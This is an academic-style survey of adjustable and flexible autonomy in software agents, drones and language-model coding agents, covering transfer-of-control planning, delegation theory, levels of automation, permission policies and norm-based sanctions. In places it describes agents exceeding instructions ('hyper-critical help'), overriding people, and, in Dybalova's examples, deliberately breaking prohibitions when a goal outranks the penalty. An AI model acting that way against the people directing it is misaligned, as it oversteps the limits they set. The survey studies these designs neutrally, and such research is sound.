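Friday chose its strategies using a Markov decision process, a planning method that works out the best action in each possible state when outcomes are uncertain. Each meeting had 2,800 states, which covered factors such as the time, the user's location and any earlier delays. Location mattered because users took an average of five minutes to answer a message on their workstation but an hour on a handheld device.

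Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe calculated the expected utility of several strategies for a user who stayed in one place:

| Meeting and user's location | Act alone | Ask and wait | Ask, then act alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Small meeting, user away from department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 |
| Small meeting, user at meeting location | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 |
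| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.7 |
| Large meeting, user away from department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 |
| Large meeting, user at meeting location | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 |

Asking and then acting was better than both extremes in five of the six situations. In the other, a large meeting with the user away, it was no better than acting alone. The ranking is more informative than the size of the numbers, because the enormous losses for waiting come from an assumption that they grow exponentially. One person's lateness for a meeting is not really trillions of times worse than another's.

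Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and their Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of these meetings were rescheduled or did not take place, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own. The four kinds of failure did not recur. The remaining mistakes were typically minor, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

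This is good evidence that the new version avoided the old one's worst behaviour, but it is not a controlled comparison. The same small research group built and used the system, and all three of the paper's authors had their own Fridays. The planner also treated any answer from a user as correct. Some users also adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't treat them as late and postpone the meeting.

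Friday asked its user most often when delaying a meeting would do a moderate amount of harm, because the right choice was least clear then. It could safely decide for itself when a delay would do little harm, and could confidently decide against a delay that would do a lot. Its autonomy therefore did not always increase with the harm a delay would do.

Users also wanted some control over how Friday used its authority. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe let them forbid or require particular actions, and some users banned meetings at lunchtime or told Friday to always ask in certain circumstances. Friday still decided when to transfer control, but these rules let users limit its choices in advance.

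For choosing presenters at research meetings, conditions varied so little that the developers could replace the planner with three lines of code that asked a human leader and then acted alone. They also tested the approach on random combinations of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. Strategies with several transfers were most useful when the harm from waiting grew at a moderate rate. If waiting did almost no harm, the agent could leave the decision to whoever was best at it. If the harm grew very fast, the agent had time for only one brief request.

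### Asking for information and keeping the decision

An agent can also ask a person for information without handing over the decision. Michael Cheng and Robin Cohen call this partial autonomy. For example, the drone might ask whether a wall has fallen across one of the routes instead of asking the responder to choose a route.

A short factual question may get a quicker answer. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the responder replies within five minutes, and that a reply raises the value of the drone's own decision from 5 to 9. If the drone acts at five minutes with or without a reply, its expected utility is 0.8 × (9 − 1) + 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 7.2. This is slightly better than any strategy in the first table, even though the responder's own decision would have been worth 10.

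Partial autonomy is a problem for the definition of autonomy as the absence of human intervention. The responder has intervened, and may have determined the route if only one is open, but control has not passed to them. The dispatcher's map in the previous section raises the same problem, except that here the drone requested the information.

Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar (2021), in *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework*, describe a similar system, in which a robot monitors its confidence in its actions and asks a human supervisor for help when that confidence drops. The supervisor can also step in without being asked, but the robot keeps the task throughout. They contrast this with adjustable autonomy and mixed-initiative systems, in which the person can take over a task completely. They argue that a complete takeover isn't feasible in some jobs,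 such as working out a moving robot's position in real time.

They tested the design on robots that mapped a building and on software that solved jigsaw puzzles. Mapping took about half as long as with traditional approaches. The puzzle software did better with this kind of supervision than when it worked alone or when the person helped only on request. If a person helps only on request, a robot gets no help with problems it hasn't detected. For instance, a robot whose laser sensor can't see a glass door may not detect the error in its map.

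The robot does not always make the decision alone, though. It can ask the supervisor to approve, reject or edit a choice, which gives the supervisor some control. The design is therefore close to partial autonomy but covers more than requests for information. It also assumes that a supervisor is ready and able to help when the robot asks, although designers have to specify what the robot will do if no reply comes.

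### Remote robots that both sides can switch

In Electric Elves, the agent usually decided when to transfer control. Mixed-initiative systems let either the agent or the person do so. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested one for disaster response. They point out that after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, operators controlled robots entirely by hand because people didn't trust the autonomous functions that some of the robots had.

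The robot had two settings. Under teleoperation, a person drove it with a joypad. Under autonomy, the person clicked on a destination and the robot drove itself there. In the human-initiative version, only the operator could switch between the settings. In the mixed-initiative version, software could also switch between them. The software measured the robot's performance during the task and used rules based on expert knowledge and a simplified account of the context to judge whether a switch would help.

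Chiou and colleagues ran one experiment in simulation and another with a real robot in a realistic environment. Across both, letting the operator switch modes led to better navigation than keeping the robot in a single mode. In the simulation, letting the software switch modes too improved navigation further. It also reduced the operators' workload and helped them with a second task, mentally rotating three-dimensional objects.

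The real robot exposed two problems with the mixed-initiative version. The software needed a better understanding of context, and it sometimes competed with the operator for control. These problems could be connected. An operator might drive slowly on purpose to inspect something, and software that measures progress towards a destination could mistake this for poor driving and take over. The evidence is therefore stronger for letting a person switch than for letting software switch as well.

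A transfer-of-control strategy avoids this kind of conflict by giving the decision to one party at a time. However, the agent controls the sequence of transfers, which an operator at a nuclear plant might reasonably reject.

Experiments that compare fixed levels of autonomy can't show whether switching between them helps. In the experiment described in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, for example, each participant supervised four agents searching for targets and worked at four levels, from identifying all targets without help to reviewing identifications the agents had already made. This design can show which level works best for a whole mission, but a team that changed levels halfway through might do better than one that stayed at any single level.

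### Language-model agents

Recent work on agents built from language models takes up the same question of how much a person intervenes. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
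|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but may have no direct way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or needs approval for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | Watches what the agent does, and can only switch it off |

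In their example, a person asks for a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level. At level 3, the agent might ask what kind of report the user wants. At level 4, it chooses a format and asks only for confirmation. At level 5, it writes the report without asking anything.

Lassiter and Bent compare these levels with an earlier scale that names the AI's role instead of the user's. The names can cause confusion because a "consultant" on the earlier scale is an AI that helps when a person calls on it, while Feng and colleagues use the word for a person whom the agent consults.

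Feng and colleagues mostly treat autonomy as fixed by design. They propose certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its tools and environment. Developers would need to renew the certificate if either changed. The user's involvement can vary from moment to moment within a level, but the level stays the same. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to classify agents by risk and requires stricter controls at the higher ones.

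Feng and colleagues also propose to measure autonomy by the least user involvement an agent needs to succeed at a set of tasks. This fits poorly with their claim that autonomy is separate from capability. Suppose a developer designs a weak agent never to ask for help. The agent is highly autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition, but it would fail most tasks without help, so the test would rate its autonomy as low.

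Usage data, by contrast, shows that the autonomy of these agents changes with use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

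Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They therefore gave the agent more autonomy as measured by approvals, but less as measured by interruptions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer checking every action in advance and instead stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, and it makes a simple count of interventions a poor measure of autonomy, because approving a routine command and stopping a mistaken plan each count as one.

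The agent also changed its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and these stops increased faster with complexity than interruptions by users did. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops. The data comes from one company's product, and a language model classified the sessions, so the pattern may not hold for other agents.

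Approving an agent's requests gives a person less control if they don't consider each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command that researchers had inserted among the requests. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

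The quality of the person's decisions, Q_H in the expected-utility formula, fell as the agent asked more questions. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe let this quality vary with time, but not with the number of previous requests. An agent that assumes the person's judgement will stay equally good may therefore ask too often and get worse decisions.

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these approvals with an automated check for most individual and team subscribers. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the person. This resembles a transfer-of-control strategy in which software decides first and the person second, although the number of blocked actions, rather than the time spent waiting, triggers the transfer.

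### When the person is remote or another agent intervenes

The idea of passing control back and forth fits one agent and one attentive user well. How it applies to a drone that loses its radio link is less clear. On the simplest version of this view, the drone becomes fully autonomous because nobody can intervene. But if it is programmed to hover until someone sends an instruction, it isn't deciding anything. Neglect tolerance gives a better answer because it depends on how long the drone can do useful work without attention, so it would be low for a drone that only hovers.

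The strategy model also works when the person is remote. Distance may make a reply slower or less likely, which changes P(t), and may give the person a poorer view of the situation, which lowers Q_H. In the drone example, if there were no chance of a reply, the best strategy would be to act at once. But the agent needs some way to estimate these values. In *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics*, Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 90 systems in which people and software analyse data together, and suggest that people could tell the software when they are available.

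Other agents are a bigger problem for a definition that mentions only human intervention. Claude Code's automated check can stop an action just as a person can. If only human intervention counts, the agent gained autonomy when the check replaced human approval. Barber and Martin's definition counts intervention by anyone, so the change only replaced one source of intervention with another. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI, but only if that AI made the original request. The automated check did not, so the agent gained autonomy under their definition, as it did under the human-only one.

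Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe's formula works for any decider, human or software, so the same mechanism can also describe transfers between software agents. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues likewise plan when a robot should transfer control to a supervisor, which may be a person or another system. Both models concern transfers that the agent itself plans. They deal less with uninvited changes by others, such as when one user's Friday agent postpones a meeting that another user's Friday was about to confirm. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe leave that kind of interaction between agents to future work.

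Several agents may also need the same person. Suppose a second drone starts asking the same responder for help, and each drone's chance of a reply in any five-minute period falls from 50% to 25%. If the first drone still gives the responder ten minutes, its expected utility falls from 6.75 to about 4.69. Asking is now worse than acting at once, which would give it 5, even though neither drone has miscalculated.

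Cheng, Micacchi and Cohen, in *Adjusting the Autonomy of Collections of Agents in Multiagent Systems*, note that researchers had given individual agents ways to adjust their autonomy but lacked a method for combining those adjustments. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, describe one approach for large groups of drones with few people, in which a separate piece of software carries a decision around the group and either gets a person's input or decides by itself.

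Some changes that researchers call adjustments of autonomy involve no transfer of control. *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* describes a multi-robot planner that lets operators change the objectives in ordinary language during a task, and counts this as adjusting autonomy. But the operator sets the objectives before and after the change, and the planner still works out how to meet them.

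## Flexible autonomy as a change in what is delegated

Some researchers think an agent's autonomy varies mainly with which choices it can make: how high-level they are, which functions they cover, and which actions the agent is allowed to take. For example, a responder might tell a drone to photograph a hospital from five marked points, then tell it to look for cracks in the walls instead. The drone works alone in both cases, but after the change it has to choose where to fly and what to photograph.

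### Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory of delegation

Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, argue that an explicit theory of delegation would help researchers work out how to adjust autonomy. They say that one agent, the client, delegates to another, the contractor, when the client makes the contractor's action part of its own plan. Either of them can be a person. The task is a pair:

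τ = (α, g)

Here α is an action and g is the result it should produce. A client who delegates an action always delegates some result too, and delegating a result always means delegating at least one action, though the client may not know which.

In weak delegation, the client and contractor have no agreement, and the client relies on something the contractor was going to do anyway. For example, a responder might plan around pictures from a news helicopter whose pilot doesn't know about the plan and remains fully autonomous. In strict delegation, the contractor accepts a request from the client and is then committed to the task.

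A client can specify a task completely, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call close delegation, or leave part of it unspecified. The table shows the hospital survey at three levels of specification.

| Instruction | What the drone chooses | What it can do if smoke hides the east wall |
|---|---|---|
| Take one picture from each of five marked points | Small corrections to its flight | Take the pictures anyway, or report failure |
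| Photograph every crack in the east wall | Its route, viewpoints and number of pictures | Try another angle, or come back later |
| Find out whether rescuers can safely enter | What evidence to collect, and how | Leave the wall and inspect the roof |

With the first instruction, the drone has what Falcone and Castelfranchi call executive autonomy, because it only carries out someone else's plan. The other two instructions give it planning autonomy. None of the three gives it goal autonomy, the freedom to have or find its own goals. The drone would need goal autonomy to decide, unasked, to search a nearby school. Falcone and Castelfranchi leave goals of this kind out of their analysis.

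A client can also leave the timing open. "Come back when the wind reaches 40 km/h" states the condition exactly, while "come back if it gets dangerous" leaves the drone to decide what counts as dangerous. Even with the wind limit, the drone has to test the condition itself, which Falcone and Castelfranchi think leaves it some discretion.

Clients sometimes leave a task open because they lack the skill to specify it or want to save effort. Falcone and Castelfranchi put more weight on the client's ignorance of local conditions. The responder, for example, can't mark good viewpoints around smoke that only the drone can see. They add that delegation to an autonomous agent is never completely closed, since the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own movements. If the contractor knows only its own part of the plan, and the client doesn't know how the contractor will do that part, they can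 be working on a plan that nobody knows in full.

Falcone and Castelfranchi use "control" to mean checking whether an action succeeded, whereas in the previous section it meant making the decision. The client can do the checking, leave it to the contractor, give it to a third party or drop it. In their theory, the contractor becomes more autonomous as the client specifies less of the task, delegates more decisions, and gives up checks or leaves them to the contractor.

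The autonomy described so far concerns how the contractor does the job. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, distinguish this execution autonomy from meta-autonomy, which depends on whether the contractor may start or reopen negotiations about the job itself. For example, a drone that must photograph the five marked points but may call back to argue for different ones has more meta-autonomy than a drone that chooses its own viewpoints but cannot question the assignment. The second drone has more execution autonomy.

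### Why either side may change the delegation

Falcone and Castelfranchi call the adjustment of autonomy bilateral because both the client and the contractor can change the delegation, increasing or reducing the contractor's autonomy. They trace changes by the client to a "crisis of trust". The client may lose trust in the contractor for only part of the task. For example, a responder who trusts a drone to fly but not to spot cracks could leave the route to the drone and check the pictures personally. A contractor may have more or less confidence in itself or in the circumstances than the client had when delegating the task.

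A contractor that lacks confidence can reduce its own autonomy, for instance by asking the responder to pick a viewpoint. One that thinks it can do better than the instructions can go beyond them. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish several levels of help, which are easiest to see if the responder asks for pictures of the east wall taken from the street:

- In literal help, the drone takes those pictures.
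- In overhelp, it takes them and photographs the north wall too.
- In critical help, it gets the same pictures from a roof because a lorry is blocking the street.
- In critical overhelp, it works from the roof and adds the north wall.
- In hyper-critical help, it sees a fire approaching the responder's own team and films that instead.

In every case except the first, the drone takes on more discretion than the responder gave it. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept that the more an agent can solve problems for itself, the less promptly it obeys and the more likely it is to do something the client didn't expect.

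They think most of the resulting conflicts are easy to settle, since the contractor means to help and the client usually expects some initiative. But a change can still do harm if other team members were relying on the original plan. If a second drone has kept clear of the street to make room for the first, the first drone's move to the roof could cause a collision. The client may also know that the contractor's idea won't work, or may object that the contractor had no authority to change the task.

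The 1999 theory is conceptual, and Falcone and Castelfranchi left its account of change over time for later work. Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022) tested one part of the theory in *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, where a robot learned how far to trust its own ability to perceive and model its user. They designed the experiment to show that users would stay satisfied with the robot's performance even as those abilities got worse. User satisfaction is a limited test, though, because people may be content with a robot that has misjudged what they need.

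### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known way of describing how much a machine does is the ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Dybalova credits the scale to Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, but they were revising and extending a scale that was already 22 years old. In their version, the levels are:

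| Level | What the computer does |
|---:|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
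| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The machine described in the first section as being at about level 6 waits for approval, so it would be at level 5 here.

The scale measures different things at different points. From level 1 to level 4, the computer does more of the work of finding and choosing options. Levels 5 and 6 change how the person can stop it. Between levels 7 and 9, the computer's freedom to act stays the same, but how much the person finds out changes. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, these last steps mainly affect checking.

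Dybalova objects that the scale leaves out the context and how complex the environment is. A drone that acts without approval and reports afterwards is at level 7 whether it is over an empty field or a crowd.

Parasuraman and colleagues addressed a different limitation, which is that a machine can do much of one part of a job and little of another. They divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Within one system, designers can automate each function to a different level. They wanted designers to choose these levels mainly by their effects on people, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be.

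The following table compares two imaginary systems, with each function scored from 1 for fully manual to 10 for fully automatic.

| Function | Damage-mapping software | Robot digger |
|---|---:|---:|
| Acquiring information | 9 | 2 |
| Analysing information | 8 | 1 |
| Deciding what to do | 2 | 8 |
| Carrying out the decision | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

The software collects pictures from drones and marks the damaged buildings, but people decide where to dig and do the digging. With the robot digger, people work out where survivors are, and the machine then plans and carries out the dig. The average is the same although the two systems do almost opposite jobs. A person can still notice that the software has marked the wrong building before anyone digs, but a bad plan by the digger may bring down rubble on a survivor.

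An average can also hide a change within one system. If engineers let the digger scan the rubble for survivors but make it wait for approval each time before it moves, it gains autonomy in acquiring information and loses it in deciding. The user-role levels for language-model agents have the same limitation, because an agent might search the web freely but need approval to send an email.

### Commands, permissions and rules

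Other researchers describe an agent's autonomy by the conditions under which it operates. Gregory Dorais and colleagues (1999), who worked on systems for human missions to Mars, used four criteria, which Dybalova summarises:

- how complex the commands are that the system carries out
- how many of its subsystems run under autonomous control
- under what circumstances it will override manual control
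- how long it operates autonomously

The first criterion resembles Falcone and Castelfranchi's openness, since a complex command such as "keep the air breathable" usually leaves the system more to decide than "open valve 3". Override is different because it concerns whether the system can act against a person's instructions. A system that does very little could still have this power. Automatic emergency brakes, for example, only brake for about a second, but they can do so while the driver's foot is on the accelerator.

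Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish what an agent is able to do from what it is permitted to do. As Dybalova describes their method, people can adjust an agent's autonomy by changing its permissions, its obligations, or the actions possible for it. They change its obligations by assigning or withdrawing tasks, and its possible actions by restricting its resources or altering its capabilities.

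An agent's real options are the actions that are both possible and permitted:

real options = possible actions ∩ permitted actions

Suppose a drone can hover, land, film and drop supplies. It has permission to hover, land, film and enter buildings, but it is too big to fit through a door. It therefore has three options, which are to hover, land or film. If the responders permit it to drop supplies, it has four, and if they also swap its frame for a smaller one, it has five. Now suppose it has an obligation to land when its battery falls below 20%. Landing is then its only acceptable option, although nobody has withdrawn a permission or made anything impossible.

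Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Policy-Based Coordination in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, explain how to apply permissions and obligations to a running system. Their software, KAoS, stores these permissions and obligations as policies, which are rules separate from the agent's own program. An authorisation policy permits or forbids an action. An obligation policy requires an action when an event or state triggers it, or waives such a requirement. While the system is running, people can use a graphical tool to add or change policies according to how competent they think the agent is in the current context.

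KAoS enforces its policies from outside the agent, so they work without the agent's cooperation. A faulty or malicious agent can't exempt itself, and people can correct a badly performing one immediately without rewriting its code. But a well-meaning agent can't exempt itself either. If a policy forbids the drone to fly above roof height, the drone can't film from higher up, even to give critical help. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, the agent may keep a good deal of execution autonomy within the policy, but it has no meta-autonomy over the policy unless someone gives it a way to ask for a change.

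The layered adjustable autonomy model of Salama Mostafa and colleagues (2015) uses what Dybalova calls intervention rules, which limit the agent's decision-making process. This seems to restrict the agent at an earlier stage than a ban on an action would. For instance, a ban would stop a drone from flying over a crowd after it had chosen that route, while a rule about its decision-making could keep the route out of its plans. With such a rule, the drone would waste less time on plans it can't use, but a person watching it might find it harder to tell whether the rule was working.

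### Whether the dimensions move together

An agent can gain freedom on one of these dimensions while losing it on another. Suppose the crew of a Mars base change the instructions for the software that runs their life support at noon:

| Criterion | Morning | Afternoon | Change in autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | "Open valve 3" | "Keep the air breathable" | More |
| Subsystems under its control | Air, water, heat and power | Air only | Less |
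| Power to override the crew | None | If oxygen becomes dangerously low | More |
| Time on its own | 6 hours | 2 hours | Less |

By the criteria of Dorais and colleagues, the software is more autonomous in the afternoon in two respects and less autonomous in the other two. Whether it has gained or lost autonomy overall depends on how much each criterion matters. Without agreed weights, one arrangement x clearly gives more autonomy than another, y, only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one:

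xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every dimension i, and xⱼ > yⱼ for at least one dimension j

The morning and afternoon arrangements fail this test in both directions, so neither is more autonomous than the other. Falcone and Castelfranchi's dimensions raise the same problem. Falcone and Castelfranchi state that a contractor becomes more autonomous as the task becomes more open or as the client gives up checks, but they provide no way to combine the two when one change raises autonomy and the other lowers it. For example, a responder who gives a drone a more open task may well watch it more closely for the first few minutes.

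This also happens outside invented examples, as with the experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent, who relaxed one form of supervision and increased another.

But some of the dimensions are connected. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that a client who leaves an action open necessarily delegates some planning too, because the contractor has to find a way to do it. In practice, software that has to keep a base habitable for a month will also need complex commands, control of many subsystems and a long time on its own. These connections may be why a single scale often works well enough for comparing very different machines, such as a remote-controlled toy and a Mars rover. It works less well for describing what changed when one machine received new instructions.

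The theories can also disagree about whether a change increases or reduces autonomy. If a responder gives an idle drone a new and open-ended job, Falcone and Castelfranchi would say that the drone has gained discretion, since it has more decisions to make for the responder. In Bradshaw and colleagues' scheme, the job is an obligation, so the drone is no longer free to do nothing. Both descriptions are correct, since the first concerns how the drone does the job and the second concerns whether it has to act at all.

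Counting choices would not solve the problem, because some choices matter more than others. A drone that picks from a hundred camera angles has less of the freedom people care about than one that decides whether to enter an occupied building. Researchers who focus on levels of abstraction argue that high-level choices matter more because they limit the choices below them. This is usually true, since a plan to search the roof rules out most movements a drone might make on the ground. But a single movement next to a trapped person could matter more than the whole plan, so a choice's level is an imperfect guide to its importance.

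### The dispute over whether levels predict performance

The levels don't have to predict anything if they are only used to describe who does what. But designers of systems that change their own level, for instance to relieve a busy operator, need to know how the change will affect the operator's work.

Early laboratory results suggested that the effects of automation depend on which function the machine takes over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Mica Endsley and David Kaber, describes an experiment in which 30 people worked on a simulated control task, with monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out divided in different ways between person and computer. While the automation worked, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions, but this arrangement made it harder for them to recover when the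 automation failed. Automating the selection of options lowered their workload and improved their awareness of the situation but did little for performance. Having the person and the computer generate options together gave worse results than leaving it to either one.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

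Critics doubted that these results apply to real workplaces. EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on whether research methods had fallen behind the technology. The issue opened with a paper by Kaber, who now questioned some of the assumptions behind models of types and levels of automation. In response, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They wanted research to move from artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face.

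In their own study, Jamieson and Skraaning varied the degree of automation for licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the trade-off that the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test because it used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance, assessed the operators' awareness poorly and may have had too few participants to detect an effect. They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings partly supported the trade-off.

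If those criticisms are right, the simulator experiment can't refute the lumberjack effect, but that doesn't show that the effect occurs in power plants. The laboratory evidence is stronger for the tasks it covers, in which one person and one computer share a job with clear steps. In a disaster response, a drone's level of autonomy might change while the responders are dealing with other drones, other people and a changing plan. A designer who gives the drone more autonomy because the model predicts a lighter workload would still need to measure whether the responders' workload fell.

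## Flexible autonomy as autonomy that varies with context

Researchers who study human-agent collectives define flexible autonomy as autonomy that varies with context. Those who study decision shares, transfers of control or delegation each specify what has to change, rather than what the change depends on. Jennings and colleagues set out the context-based idea in 2014 as part of ORCHID, a British research project on human-agent collectives. One of those colleagues, Tom Rodden, helped to supervise Dybalova's thesis, for which she built and tested a system based on the idea.

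### Guidance, authority and control

Jennings and colleagues describe flexible autonomy differently in different parts of their article:

- Agents "sometimes take actions in a completely autonomous way", without consulting people, and sometimes work under much closer human guidance.
- Flexible autonomy "varies the human-agent authority relationships in a context-dependent manner".
- The research problem is "how we balance control between users and agents".

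They don't compare these descriptions, and probably meant the same thing by all of them. But human guidance, authority and control can change separately. Suppose a software agent assigns volunteers to search teams each morning, and a coordinator has to approve the list. One morning the coordinator approves it without reading it. The agent has had less human guidance than usual, but the coordinator could still have rejected the list, so the authority relationship hasn't changed. The balance of control has shifted only if control means using the power to decide, rather than just having it.

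The word "balance" is also accurate only when people gain control as agents lose it, as when a responder takes over a drone's controls. It doesn't describe what happens when a new rule restricts everyone. For example, if neither people nor drones may enter a building that might collapse, both have fewer choices and neither gains control over the other.

Only the description in terms of authority mentions context, which Jennings and colleagues explain through examples. A person may get a more urgent request and take a less hands-on role, or an agent may meet something unexpected and need help with a task it had planned to finish alone. Context here includes the person's workload, the agent's abilities and the state of the world around them. They point out that in some settings agents are already in charge and people support them, such as when a car parks itself or software trades shares. They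 leave open when people need to be in control and when software should override them.

Jennings combined two of the descriptions in *Human-Agent Collectives*, the slides for a 2015 talk. In this version, agents sometimes act without reference to their human owner, people are sometimes much more closely involved in key decisions, and this varies with context. The description is narrower because it mentions an owner. For example, an aid organisation's drone that follows a fire officer's instructions may be acting without reference to its owner, but not without reference to people.

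### Dybalova's definition

Dybalova defines autonomy as freedom to select a course of action, and flexible autonomy as autonomy whose degree varies with context. She uses "context" to mean "any relevant features of the environment". Her software represents context as a set of facts, each true or false, and treats each combination as a different context. Ten facts would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts, though many might not affect what an agent should do.

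Her definition differs from the descriptions by Jennings and colleagues in two ways. It applies to every member of a collective, so a person's autonomy can vary as well as an agent's. She expects a team will sometimes need to restrict one member while giving another more freedom. The definition also doesn't require human involvement to change. A drone could lose autonomy because a computer program applied a rule to it, without anyone stepping in.

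Dybalova defines context by the environment, which makes it less clear whether a member's own condition counts. Jennings and colleagues list tiredness among rescuers as one reason to change who does what. A tired rescuer could be a relevant part of everyone else's environment, but Dybalova's system could not detect tiredness. She suggests that later systems could measure people's stress and give agents more autonomy when it is high.

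### Norms with conditions, deadlines and sanctions

Dybalova varies autonomy through norms, which are explicit obligations and prohibitions that apply under stated conditions and carry a sanction. Designers can make a norm impossible to break, as when KAoS blocks a forbidden action, or they can allow violations and penalise them. She chose penalties because they leave members more autonomy.

She writes an obligation as:

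⟨l, c, O(ι, o, d, s)⟩

The symbols have these meanings:

- l is a label for the norm.
- c is the condition that activates it.
- ι is the member who has the obligation.
- o is the state of the environment which that member must bring about.
- d is the deadline.
- s is the sanction for missing it.

A prohibition has a similar form, ⟨l, c, F(ι, p, s)⟩, where p is a state that the member must avoid. The penalty applies once for a missed obligation, but every time a member breaks a prohibition. A separate program, the "normative organisation", monitors the environment, activates norms when their conditions become true, and applies the sanctions. Software agents receive the norms as code, and people read them on a screen in English.

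Her simplest example is an agent walking to a shop to buy sweets. It can cross the grass or keep to the pavement, but a norm prohibits walking on wet grass. The agent can take either route whether the grass is wet or dry, but it incurs a penalty if it crosses the grass when it is wet.

It is not obvious how much autonomy the agent has lost. In Bradshaw and colleagues' scheme, a prohibited action is no longer one of the agent's real options. Under a system of penalties, the action remains an option, and how much the penalty limits the agent's freedom depends on how much the agent wants to avoid it. A fine of one point would hardly restrict an agent that had a thousand. Dybalova refers to degrees of autonomy but gives no formula for measuring them.

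She also locates flexible autonomy in both the organisation, which changes the constraints on an agent when the context changes, and the agent, which then decides which norms to obey and which to break. One could call an agent that ignores a prohibition less autonomous, because it is restricted, or more autonomous, because it chose whether to comply. Van der Vecht's view that an autonomous agent controls outside influences on its decisions fits the second description better.

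The software could not fully carry out the grass example because, as Dybalova acknowledges, it couldn't express a ban on walking on grass while it is raining. She left out deadlines for prohibitions so that agents could still work out what to do in a reasonable time, which meant the software could start a prohibition when a condition became true but could not end it when the condition stopped being true. A change in the weather could therefore reduce an agent's freedom through a prohibition but not restore it. Obligations were more flexible because they ended at their deadlines.

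### How an agent weighs a sanction against a goal

Each software agent ranks its goals and the sanctions it might incur. Dybalova illustrates this with a treasure hunt, in which priority 1 is the most important and 10 the least. An agent will lose 100 points if it doesn't collect some gold within five minutes, and it ranks this sanction at priority 10. The journey takes three minutes, so the agent sets off.

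Suppose the only gold the agent can find is under water, and breaking a prohibition on entering water carries a penalty of 500 points, which the agent ranks at priority 5. The agent leaves the gold and accepts the smaller penalty for not collecting it. She adds that if gold became scarce, collecting it would become a higher priority and the agent would go into the water.

An agent in another game does break a prohibition. It controls a truck that has to reach a certain place. It ranks reaching that place (priority 3) above avoiding the sanction for entering a forbidden area (priority 4), and ranks dropping part of its load last (priority 5). It will therefore cross the forbidden area to reach its destination, but not to drop its load.

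The general rule is that an agent keeps a plan π only if both of these conditions hold:

time now + time needed for π ≤ deadline for π

importance of π's goal ≥ importance of every prohibition that π would break

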